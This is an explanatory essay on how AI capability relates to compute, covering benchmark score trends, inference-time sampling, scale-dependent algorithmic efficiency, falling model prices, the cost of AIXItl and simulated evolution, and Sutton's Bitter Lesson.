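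Since September 2024, the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026 (Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, 11 November), and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it later that month. Epoch AI's trend, fitted to models released up to June, implied a score of 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range of 164 to 174, so the record is at the top of that range.

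Some of the excess may come from how Epoch AI calculates the scores. It refits all of them together whenever it adds results, so a model's score can change without anyone retesting it. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, and the November newsletter gave it 169. If refitting raised Fable 5.2's score by a similar amount, the model would be only about 3 points above the trend without that increase.

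A single score also hides differences between tasks. In Lee's analysis, GPT-6 Astra was 2 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but 3 points behind it on software engineering. A model with a record score on the index may also still be unable to do a given job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

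### Spending more compute on each answer

Before September 2024, the highest ECI score rose by 6 points a year. It began rising faster with OpenAI's first reasoning models, which use much more inference compute because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

Writing helps because a network does a fixed number of steps for each token. A calculation that needs more steps can't be finished in one token, but the model can write down an intermediate result and continue from there. Each token takes roughly $2N$ FLOP for a model with $N$ parameters, so a model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to write 10,000 tokens.

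A model can also attempt the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With a 1% chance per attempt, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one correct answer. The user still has to find it among the wrong ones. Suppose a checker looks at the answers in order and returns the first one that passes, and suppose it always passes correct answers. Letting through just one wrong answer in a hundred makes a large difference:

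| Attempts | Success with a perfect checker | Success if 1% of wrong answers pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 44% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 50% |

With the imperfect checker, more attempts cannot raise the success rate above about 50%, because about half the answers that pass are wrong. On a harder problem, with a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, the limit would be 9%. Harder problems therefore need a more reliable checker. Majority voting also has a limit. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, more votes only make the wrong answer more likely to win.

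Experiments show the same pattern. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a language model fix software bugs and checked its fixes with automatic tests. It fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. On math problems without an automatic checker, the share with at least one correct answer also kept rising with the number of attempts. But when the final answer was chosen by majority vote or by a network trained to score answers, accuracy improved little after several hundred attempts.

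This may partly explain why, in the AI Security Institute's tests, larger token budgets kept improving performance on computer security but not on medical conversations. A model attempting an attack can see whether it worked, but a model giving medical advice gets no such signal.

The ECI table gives some idea of what extra inference is worth for the strongest models. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions that spend more compute on each answer:

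| Model | Standard version | Pro version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.1 | 147.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

Most of these scores are uncertain by 2 or 3 points either way, so no single gap is conclusive, but the Pro version scored higher in all five comparisons. Even the largest gain equals less than three months of progress at 14 points a year. The standard versions already reason at length, so the Pro versions add compute where the curve seems fairly flat. Going from little reasoning to a lot brings a larger gain. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, and the one that reasons at length scored 5.7 points higher than the one that answers directly. Alibaba had trained the two differently, though, so inference compute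 doesn't explain the whole gap.

A model's score is therefore incomplete without its effort setting, and Epoch AI's records include it, as in "GPT-5 (high)" and "Claude Opus 4.6 (max)". Testers can also compare models across a range of settings. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, ran GPT-6 Astra at every effort setting from low to maximum. At each setting, no other model matched its score with fewer output tokens. At maximum effort, it equalled Claude Fable 5.1 with about a third of the tokens. It didn't necessarily use a third of the compute, because a token may take more compute in one model than in another.

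### Is intelligence the logarithm of compute?

Elo in Hex and capability on Ho and colleagues' scale both rise in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Some people conclude that intelligence is the logarithm of compute and data. They point out that success on a typical benchmark follows a symmetrical S-shaped curve when the horizontal axis is logarithmic, and that psychologists use the same kind of curve to model how a person's chance of answering an IQ question depends on ability. If the logarithmic scale corresponds to the ability scale, each tenfold increase in compute should add a fixed number of IQ points, so exponential growth in compute would bring only steady growth in intelligence.

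If each tenfold increase in compute adds 50 IQ points, which is a guess, going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 orders of magnitude more compute. By Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, it would also take 9 orders of magnitude more training data. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so this would mean more than 10²¹ tokens, far more text than people have ever written. On these assumptions, scaling up today's methods could never reach an IQ of 1,000.

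One objection is that the S-curves are partly artificial. People design benchmarks to be hard but not impossible for current models, and stop using them once every model scores close to 100%. Similar-looking curves would therefore appear however fast AI was improving. This is a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from the width of the curves, but it doesn't explain the straight line for the LLaMA models. Meta trained all four at about the same time, and people didn't choose which benchmarks to use based on any of them.

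A deeper objection is that the logarithm depends on the choice of scale. Define a new measure of capability, $G = e^C$, and a new measure of difficulty, $H = e^D$. Ho and colleagues' formula then becomes

$$\frac{\text{score}}{1 - \text{score}} = \left(\frac{G}{H}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The version with $G$ predicts the same score as the version with $C$ for every model on every benchmark, so no test result can be evidence for $C$ over $G$. But $G$ is proportional to $F^k$, so it grows as a power of compute instead of a logarithm. With $k$ at 0.18, ten times the compute multiplies $G$ by about 1.5.

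The same is true of games. Neumann and Gros measure players by Bradley–Terry strength, $\gamma$. A player's expected score is their own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. This is the Elo formula again, with $\gamma = 10^{R/400}$ for a player rated $R$. In Jones's Hex games, players gain 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, so $\gamma$ grows as compute to the power 500/400, or 1.25, which is slightly more than proportional.

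Measuring capability by time horizon gives a third answer. Ho and colleagues found that the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete as METR measures it, is roughly proportional to $e^{3.69C}$. If that relation holds along the line for the LLaMA models, the time horizon grows as compute to the power 3.69 × 0.18, or about 0.66, and ten times the compute allows tasks 4.6 times as long. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of time horizons before fitting trends because progress then looks roughly linear. It also warns that equal steps on the index don't mean equal steps in other things people care about. When it launched the index, 5 points corresponded to about a doubling of the time horizon.

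So the claim that "intelligence grows only logarithmically" doesn't by itself show that AI progress will be slow or that its effects will be small. The compute needed to get from one model's level to another's is the same whatever scale we use to measure intelligence. If a recipe needs ten times the compute for that step, the next step of the same size on Ho and colleagues' scale needs another factor of ten. Whether that next step is worth the money depends on which tasks it makes possible. We can't infer those tasks from an IQ score of 1,000, because IQ describes how people compare with other people.

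Both sides are also extrapolating from trends measured over a short range. The four LLaMA models cover little more than one order of magnitude of compute, and Jones's trend in Hex ended at perfect play.

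## Do better algorithms help equally at every amount of compute?

Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given capability about fivefold a year. Their estimate assumes that a new algorithm leaves the slope of capability against compute unchanged, so one that cuts a university's compute needs fivefold does the same for the largest AI company. If new algorithms change the slope, the saving depends on how much compute a developer has.

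### Shifting the curve or steepening it

Suppose an old training method scores 50 points with 10¹⁸ FLOP and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute. One new method adds 6 points at every budget. Another adds nothing at 10¹⁸ FLOP but gains 12 points per tenfold increase:

$$p_{\text{old}} = 50 + 10x \qquad p_{\text{shifted}} = 56 + 10x \qquad p_{\text{steeper}} = 50 + 12x$$

where $x = \log_{10}(C/10^{18})$ and $C$ is the training compute. Let $m(C)$ be the factor by which the old method would need more compute to match the new one, so that $p_{\text{new}}(C) = p_{\text{old}}(m \cdot C)$. Solving for $m$ gives

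$$m_{\text{shifted}} = 10^{0.6} \approx 4 \qquad m_{\text{steeper}} = \left(\frac{C}{10^{18}}\right)^{0.2}$$

| Training budget (FLOP) | Old method | Shifted curve | Steeper curve | Saving, shifted | Saving, steeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 50 | 56 | 50 | 4-fold | none |
| 10²¹ | 80 | 86 | 86 | 4-fold | 4-fold |
| 10²⁴ | 110 | 116 | 122 | 4-fold | 16-fold |

The two new methods tie at 10²¹ FLOP, so a researcher who tested them only at that budget would see no difference. Below 10¹⁸ FLOP, the steeper method is worse than the old one. The steeper method is a scale-dependent improvement, like alpha-beta pruning, whose reduction in computation grows with search depth.

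Researchers call $m$ the compute-equivalent gain and usually report it as a single number. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues instead treat it as a function of compute. They wanted to explain a 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and others, who compared hundreds of language models and concluded that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

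### Many small savings

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, in which they removed or replaced one component of a model at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Their model was a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, and had only 3.6 million parameters.

| Change | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
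| Adjusting the parameters with AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| A newer way of marking each token's position (rotary encoding) | 1.44-fold |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU) | 1.17-fold |
| A different schedule for the size of the training steps | less than 1.05-fold |

No item on the list saves as much as a factor of two, and the savings overlap. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" transformer with four components in the style of 2017. Multiplying the separate savings predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. (Another reading of the training curves gives 2.7.) They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Testing parts one at a time can therefore exaggerate how much each one saves.

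At this small scale, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older rival that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. For changes that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, published estimates give further gains of about 2 times for mixture-of-experts designs (which run only part of the network for each token), 3 times for better data and 1.6 times for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying all four factors gives about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 to explain.

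### Two large savings that grow

To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to about 20 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. They fitted these curves to the best loss at each amount of compute:

$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = 1.9 + \frac{39.7}{C^{0.067}} \qquad L_{\text{transformer}} = 1.9 + \frac{86.2}{C^{0.093}}$$

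The transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute increases. If the transformer uses compute $C$, setting the two losses equal shows that the LSTM needs a multiple of $C$ that grows as $C^{0.093/0.067 - 1}$, or about $C^{0.39}$. Every tenfold increase in $C$ therefore raises that multiple by a factor of roughly 2.4. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extending the curves to the amounts of compute used in 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, gives a multiple of about 77.

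The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093, so the components developers have added since 2017 mostly shift the curve. The choice between AdamW and plain gradient descent also mostly shifts it.

The second growing saving came from replacing Kaplan and colleagues' rule for dividing compute between model size and data with Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, known as Chinchilla scaling. The two rules lead to similar models at 10¹⁹ FLOP. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a model would have about 1.2 trillion parameters and 140 billion training tokens under Kaplan's rule, and about 41 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens under Chinchilla's. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the compute saved by switching, which is almost nothing at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 3.4-fold at 10²² and about 18-fold at 10²⁴. These figures assume that Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted loss formula is correct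 and that developers followed Kaplan's rule before they switched, which is unclear for many models.

Gundlach and colleagues then put the pieces together for 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute budget of a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Saving | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, sized by Kaplan's rule | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
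| Scale-independent improvements | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the reconstructed gain, measured in logarithms because the savings multiply. Without the scale-independent improvements, which make up the other 12%, the total gain would be about 1,300-fold instead of 3,360-fold, so they would still cut the compute a developer needs by more than half.

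The reconstruction falls short of the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5. Better data, better tokenizers and many small unrecorded improvements could explain the gap, as could an error in the exponents.

The same reconstruction gives a gain of perhaps 20-fold for someone who kept training models with 10¹⁶ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues put ten years of hardware progress under Moore's law at 32-fold, so a small developer may have gained more from better chips than from better algorithms.

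### How far the extrapolation reaches

These large numbers are extrapolated from very small models. By the $6ND$ rule, the largest transformer in the experiments used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so reaching the 2023 budget means extending the curves by almost five orders of magnitude. Over that range, a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the estimated saving.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger. If they require the adjusted curve to pass through the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. If they change only the exponent, it ranges from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The first range is more sensible, because the second includes curves that don't match the measurements. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain on a log scale across the adjustments they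 tried.

The curves fit the data closely, so the main worry is whether the comparison was fair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and published very little on scaling LSTMs. Better settings at each size might give the LSTM a steeper curve. Similarly, researchers long considered plain gradient descent much worse than Adam for training transformers, until a 2025 study found that most of the gap disappears with the right settings. Exponents also vary with data and tokenizer. Hoffmann and colleagues' transformers, for example, had an exponent of 0.154.

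Other experiments have had mixed results. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that transformers also scale more steeply than LSTMs on speech, while several earlier studies found that changing the architecture or optimizer hardly affected the exponent. There is fairly good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, but how large that advantage is at 10²² FLOP is much less certain, since nobody has trained an LSTM anywhere near large enough to check.

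### Progress relative to which algorithm?

In the invented example, the old method would need 4 times as much compute to match a model trained with the steeper method at 10²¹ FLOP, and 16 times as much to match one trained at 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone who estimated algorithmic progress from those two models would conclude that algorithms had become four times more efficient, even though both models were trained with the same method.

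Gundlach and colleagues argue that estimates of real progress have this problem. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that all use the same algorithm, with budgets that grow over time. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the LSTM would fall further behind at each larger budget. The rate of progress is zero if the baseline is an ordinary transformer, since they assume that mixture-of-experts models are twice as efficient at every budget.

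Both rates are correct. The first is useful for working out how much compute the LSTM would need to match today's models, but not for predicting how much better next year's algorithms will be than this year's. A steady exponential trend in algorithmic efficiency could therefore come from one old discovery and a steady rise in spending.

### If compute stopped growing

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, estimates how much slower progress would have been if compute had not grown. It uses figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. With actual compute growth, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from replacing the LSTM with the transformer,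 so a developer who already had transformers and stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP would have seen far less progress.

An extreme version of this idea is easy to write down. Economists usually measure algorithmic progress as whatever rise in capability the growth in compute doesn't explain. With capability $C$, algorithmic quality $A$ and training compute $T$, that amounts to assuming $C = A \cdot T$. In an appendix, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compare this with

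$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

Here better algorithms raise capability only while $A$ is smaller than $T$. After that, the extra quality is useless until compute catches up. In arbitrary units:

| Algorithmic quality $A$ | Compute $T$ | Capability if $C = A \cdot T$ | Capability if $C = \min(A,T) \cdot T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
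| 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 40,000 |

With compute fixed at 100, capability can never exceed 100², or 10,000, however good the algorithms become. Doubling the compute then quadruples capability, because the developer can also use algorithms that already existed but needed more compute. If this model were right, AI systems that improved their own algorithms on a fixed stock of chips would eventually stop getting better.

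Cunningham and colleagues offer the model as an extreme case and also suggest a different explanation for the historical pattern. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected larger compute budgets. A company that plans to use ten times the compute next year has little reason to look for ideas that help only small models. If budgets had stayed fixed, researchers might have looked for ways to get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists use the term "directed technical change" for the way prices and available resources influence what inventors work on.

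One of Cunningham and colleagues' own figures gives this explanation some support. The time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, compared with the 1.5-fold a year that Cunningham and colleagues take from Gundlach and colleagues' work for small budgets in general. Matching GPT-2 is now a small-scale problem, but it has had plenty of attention because programmers compete to train small GPT-2-style models as fast as possible. However, training time isn't the same as compute, because code that uses the chips more fully can shorten a run without saving any operations.

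Cunningham and colleagues write that Gundlach and colleagues show "conclusively" that $C = A \cdot T$ is wrong. That seems too strong, given how far the curves have to be extrapolated. Even if past savings did grow with scale, we can't infer from them what researchers would have found if they had searched under a fixed budget.

### Evidence from newer methods

Gundlach and colleagues' study stops at 2023 and treats mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold saving in compute. Forethought points to two later estimates of that saving, 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰. The estimates differ in size, but in both studies the saving grows with compute. If they are right, scale-dependent changes account for more than 88% of the reconstructed gain. The example with zero progress would also need correcting, because the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over ordinary transformers would grow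 with compute, again without any new discovery.

Other improvements may shrink or even reverse with scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought also cites, found that removing low-quality text from the training data helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best to remove nothing.

For reasoning models, the most important method to test is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers, so the model must sometimes succeed in order to learn. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has only about a 10% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred, so it will usually learn nothing from those attempts. Forethought also cites reports that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. It expects this kind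 of training to be scale-dependent but considers the evidence inconclusive, since nobody has measured how much compute it saves at different scales, as Gundlach and colleagues did for pretraining.

Larger compute budgets may also make good algorithms easier to recognise. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. At today's budgets, a well-built transformer might be 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM, and a badly built one might still be 100 times as efficient, which researchers would almost certainly notice. At small budgets, a well-built one is only eight times as efficient, and a few poor settings might hide most of that advantage.

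This matters for proposals to limit the size of training runs. One proposed treaty that Forethought discusses would cap them at 10²⁴ FLOP, and its drafters expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall threefold every year. If much of that fall depends on ever larger runs, a cap would hold back capabilities for longer than the drafters expect. But Forethought doesn't make a firm forecast from the past rate, because the methods that work at 10³² FLOP may be more numerous or more powerful than those researchers found on the way to 10²⁷.

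### Why falling prices are a different measure

Customers notice AI's efficiency gains mostly through lower prices. The cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

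The 13-fold yearly figure measures what customers pay to run a finished model, whereas Gundlach and colleagues estimate the compute needed to train one. It doesn't mean that algorithms improve 13-fold a year, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new level of performance until competitors reach it. One reader added that AI companies have been selling at a loss, with investors covering the difference.

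Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the best-value models, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They then restricted the analysis to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers can't charge much more than the computing costs. After they divided out the fall in hardware prices, the remaining decline was about 3-fold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

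Even that 3-fold figure includes not only new algorithms in the narrow sense but also better data, mixture-of-experts designs and distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one. A distilled model can be very cheap to run, but somebody must first train the large model. A developer who could afford only the small model couldn't have made that saving alone.

In the same price data, the cost of models with the highest GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for those with the lowest. This looks like scale dependence, and better algorithms might help the highest-scoring models more. But high scores were also reached more recently, and Roodman and Bye's results show that prices fall fastest soon after a score is first reached.

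Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available models on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and wrote longer chains of reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast at a fixed cost per run as they did when spending rose.

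## Can enough hardware replace algorithmic insight?

A developer with a working algorithm, a very large budget and no new ideas can increase capability only by adding compute. How capable the system can become this way depends on the algorithm. In theory, some algorithms are so general that enough compute would make further ideas unnecessary.

### AIXI, an agent with unlimited compute

Hutter points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) that unlimited compute wouldn't make AI trivial. With it, a machine could play perfect chess by searching every line to the end, but it couldn't drive a car that way, because nobody can write down the rules of traffic as completely as the rules of chess. An agent in the real world has to work out the rules while it acts. AIXI, which Genewein and colleagues compare with language models, is Hutter's mathematical definition of an agent that does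 this as well as possible.

AIXI treats the world as an unknown computer program. At each step, it takes every program that would have produced exactly what the agent has observed so far. It then scores each possible plan $\pi$ by adding up the reward the plan would earn under each of those programs:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, R(\pi, q)$$

Here $q$ is one of the programs, $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, and $R(\pi, q)$ is the total future reward if the agent follows the plan $\pi$ and the world is $q$. AIXI takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result, discards the programs that predicted something else, and starts again.

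Suppose AIXI has pressed a button ten times and got a reward each time. One program that fits this history predicts a reward for every press. Another predicts rewards for the first ten presses and none after that, but it has to contain the number ten, so it is longer. If it needs ten extra bits, it gets about a thousandth of the first program's weight, and AIXI presses the button again.

By definition, AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, but no computer can run it. Some of the programs AIXI sums over run forever without producing their next output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them all. A computer can approximate AIXI more closely given more time, but Genewein and colleagues say that with brute-force approximations, compute must grow very rapidly to produce steady gains in intelligence.

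### AIXItl, and what it would cost

Hutter also designed AIXItl, a version that a computer could run. It considers only programs at most $l$ bits long that take at most $t$ steps per decision.

Before it starts, the machine writes out every string of symbols of a chosen length and checks whether the string is a valid proof that some program never overstates its expected reward. It keeps the programs that have such a proof and are short enough. At each step, it runs all of them. Each one outputs an action and an estimate of the expected reward, and the machine takes the action with the highest estimate. Without the proofs, a useless program could be selected every time by outputting an enormous estimate.

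Hutter proves that, judged by these justified claims, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits. If a program with human-level intelligence could meet all the conditions, AIXItl would match it without anyone having to write that program, so compute would replace algorithmic insight.

The price is that there are about $2^l$ programs to run, so each step takes time of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. Each extra bit of program length doubles the work. The table assumes that every program needs only a single operation:

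| Longest program allowed | About as long as | Operations for one decision |
|---|---|---|
| 88 bits | 11 characters | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 1,000 bits | 125 characters | 10³⁰¹ |
| 3,200 bits | 400 characters, or a dozen short lines of code | 10⁹⁶³ |

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. AIXItl would need all of that compute to make one decision, even if it considered only programs of up to eleven characters. A thousand times as much compute would raise that limit by ten bits, or a little more than one character.

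No compute budget could reach the figure in the second row. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe had done 10²⁰ operations a second since the Big Bang, the total would be about 4 × 10¹¹⁷ operations. The figure in the third row is roughly the length of a bare minimax procedure.

A short program can learn from experience, so it doesn't have to contain everything the agent will ever know, but there are still too many short programs to try them all. A program of 1,000 characters has 8,000 bits, which means about 10²⁴⁰⁸ candidates.

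These figures also leave out checking the proofs, which Hutter expects would take much longer than all the decisions the agent could make in any reasonable time.

A program with a small $l$ can also need a huge $t$. RSA, a standard encryption method, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a large number. A program that tries every possible factor is very short, so AIXI would need little data to learn how to break RSA. For a 2,048-bit number, though, the program might have to do about 10³⁰⁸ divisions.

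Hutter also notes that the guarantee does not cover programs that choose excellent actions but cannot prove how much reward those actions will bring, because AIXItl has no way to identify them. Today's neural networks may well be such programs, as nobody can derive these proofs from their weights.

### Rerunning evolution

Natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding it, so another way to avoid having ideas would be to repeat evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate what that would take. They assume that the world's animals have about 10²⁵ neurons at any one time, and that the computer has to get through a billion years of evolution in one year. Depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are, they arrive at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second. (The inputs they list seem to give 10³⁴ for the simplest neurons,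 so the low end may be too low.)

The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at about 10¹⁶ FLOPS. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century of growth at that rate would add 15 orders of magnitude, only just reaching the bottom of the range at about 10³¹ FLOPS.

Another well-known estimate gives total computation instead of speed. It assumes that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time over about 10¹⁶ seconds, and that each brain did about 10,000 FLOP per second. Multiplying these gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* suggests 1.79 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP as a better upper bound.

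If a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP, then 10⁴¹ FLOP costs 10²³ dollars, about a billion times the world's annual economic output. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year over the long run. At that rate, the price would fall to $100 billion in 68 years, or about 64 with the lower estimate, which is far shorter than the wait for AIXItl.

The compute actually needed could be much lower because evolution wasn't directed at producing intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that much of natural selection went into things like the contest between immune systems and parasites, and that mutations kept recurring even though they had always been lethal. An engineer could avoid this waste. Shulman and Bostrom think this might reduce the compute needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they know of no good basis for choosing between these figures.

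It could also be much higher. Both estimates count only the brains, so simulating a detailed world for the animals to live in would take more compute. Intelligence may also have evolved on Earth by luck. If it evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, anyone wondering how likely it was to evolve would still live on a planet where it had. Our own existence is therefore weak evidence that a single rerun of evolution would produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom think other evidence, such as similar abilities evolving independently in different animals, rules out some of the ways in which intelligence could be very hard to evolve.

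The possible savings in compute all come from ideas, such as better tests of intelligence, simpler environments and a smarter way to choose which variants to keep. At the optimistic end, these ideas would reduce the compute needed by 25 orders of magnitude, while a century of hardware progress would provide 15. So evolution is at best an example of compute replacing insight in principle, and anyone who hoped to reproduce it this century would also need a good deal of insight.

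### The Bitter Lesson

The history of AI offers a more practical case for hardware. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that general methods that can use more and more compute have repeatedly beaten methods based on human knowledge, and by a large margin. In chess, most researchers had tried to program an understanding of the game, and were dismayed when deep search beat Kasparov in 1997. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods that did much more calculation beat systems with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

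Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, sees a recurring pattern in AI. Researchers build their own knowledge into their systems, which helps at first. Then progress levels off, and a breakthrough eventually comes from search or learning on a much larger scale.

Sutton thinks researchers keep making this mistake because compute grows little during a typical project. The two invented chess programs whose curves cross illustrate this. At 10 milliseconds per move, program A, which has the knowledge, leads program B, which searches better, by 400 points. If compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, B takes eleven years to catch up. A three-year project ends with about 3.4 times as much compute, and A is still almost 300 points ahead.

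Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, described a similar change in May 2024. In about 2011, a shortage of good algorithms was the main limit on AI, and he might not have known what to do with a computer ten times as large. Then in 2020 OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3 showed that simply training a bigger model improved it on many practical tasks. After that, he would have known exactly how to use the larger computer and would have asked for more. Better algorithms still helped but were no longer necessary, though perhaps only for a while.

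Karpathy's remark is good evidence that hardware can matter more than ideas at a particular time. It is also evidence that the ideas have to come before the hardware, since the same tenfold increase did little for Karpathy until researchers had a method that could use it.

Extra compute may have been more useful in 2011 than it seemed. In 2012, the neural network AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its developers had trained it on two graphics cards, and its basic design dated from the 1980s. So part of the missing insight was knowing which existing algorithm would benefit from more compute.

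Sutton doesn't claim that more compute will make every method work. The knowledge-based systems in these examples are the ones that levelled off. In his account of speech recognition, computing power became plentiful, but researchers also had to find a good way to use it.

Preferring general methods is not enough either. LSTMs and transformers both learn language from data with hardly any built-in grammar, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that transformers make far better use of large amounts of compute. Even the vision networks that Sutton praises have some human insight built in. They use convolution, which applies the same pattern detector to every part of an image, because an object looks much the same wherever it appears.

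### Brute force and efficient search

Genewein and colleagues start from Sutton's idea that more compute allows more search, but object that brute-force search fails in chess and nearly every other field beyond toy problems. In their view, breakthroughs came from making search more efficient, for example with rules of thumb or learned estimates of who is winning, which let a program stop searching sooner.

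Plain minimax improves with more compute, but very slowly, so "fails" is a little strong for chess. Genewein and colleagues mention chess engines as a case where more compute means more intelligence. That is also right, because modern engines search efficiently and benefit from faster hardware.

The travelling salesman problem is a more extreme case. The task is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. With $n$ cities, there are $(n-1)!/2$ possible routes. If checking a route took one operation, Grok 4's training compute would be enough to check every route through 27 cities. A million times as much compute would be enough for 31.

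With better algorithms, researchers have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities, according to *Complexity no Bar to AI*. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one.

That essay replies to people who think extra compute will be almost worthless to AI because so many problems get harder this quickly. It lists several ways around the difficulty, such as accepting an approximate answer or using an algorithm that is fast in typical cases. Another is to change the problem, as warehouse owners do when they mark the floor so that robots can always locate themselves. Most of these are new ideas, though the essay also mentions that an AI system might get thousands or millions of times as much hardware.

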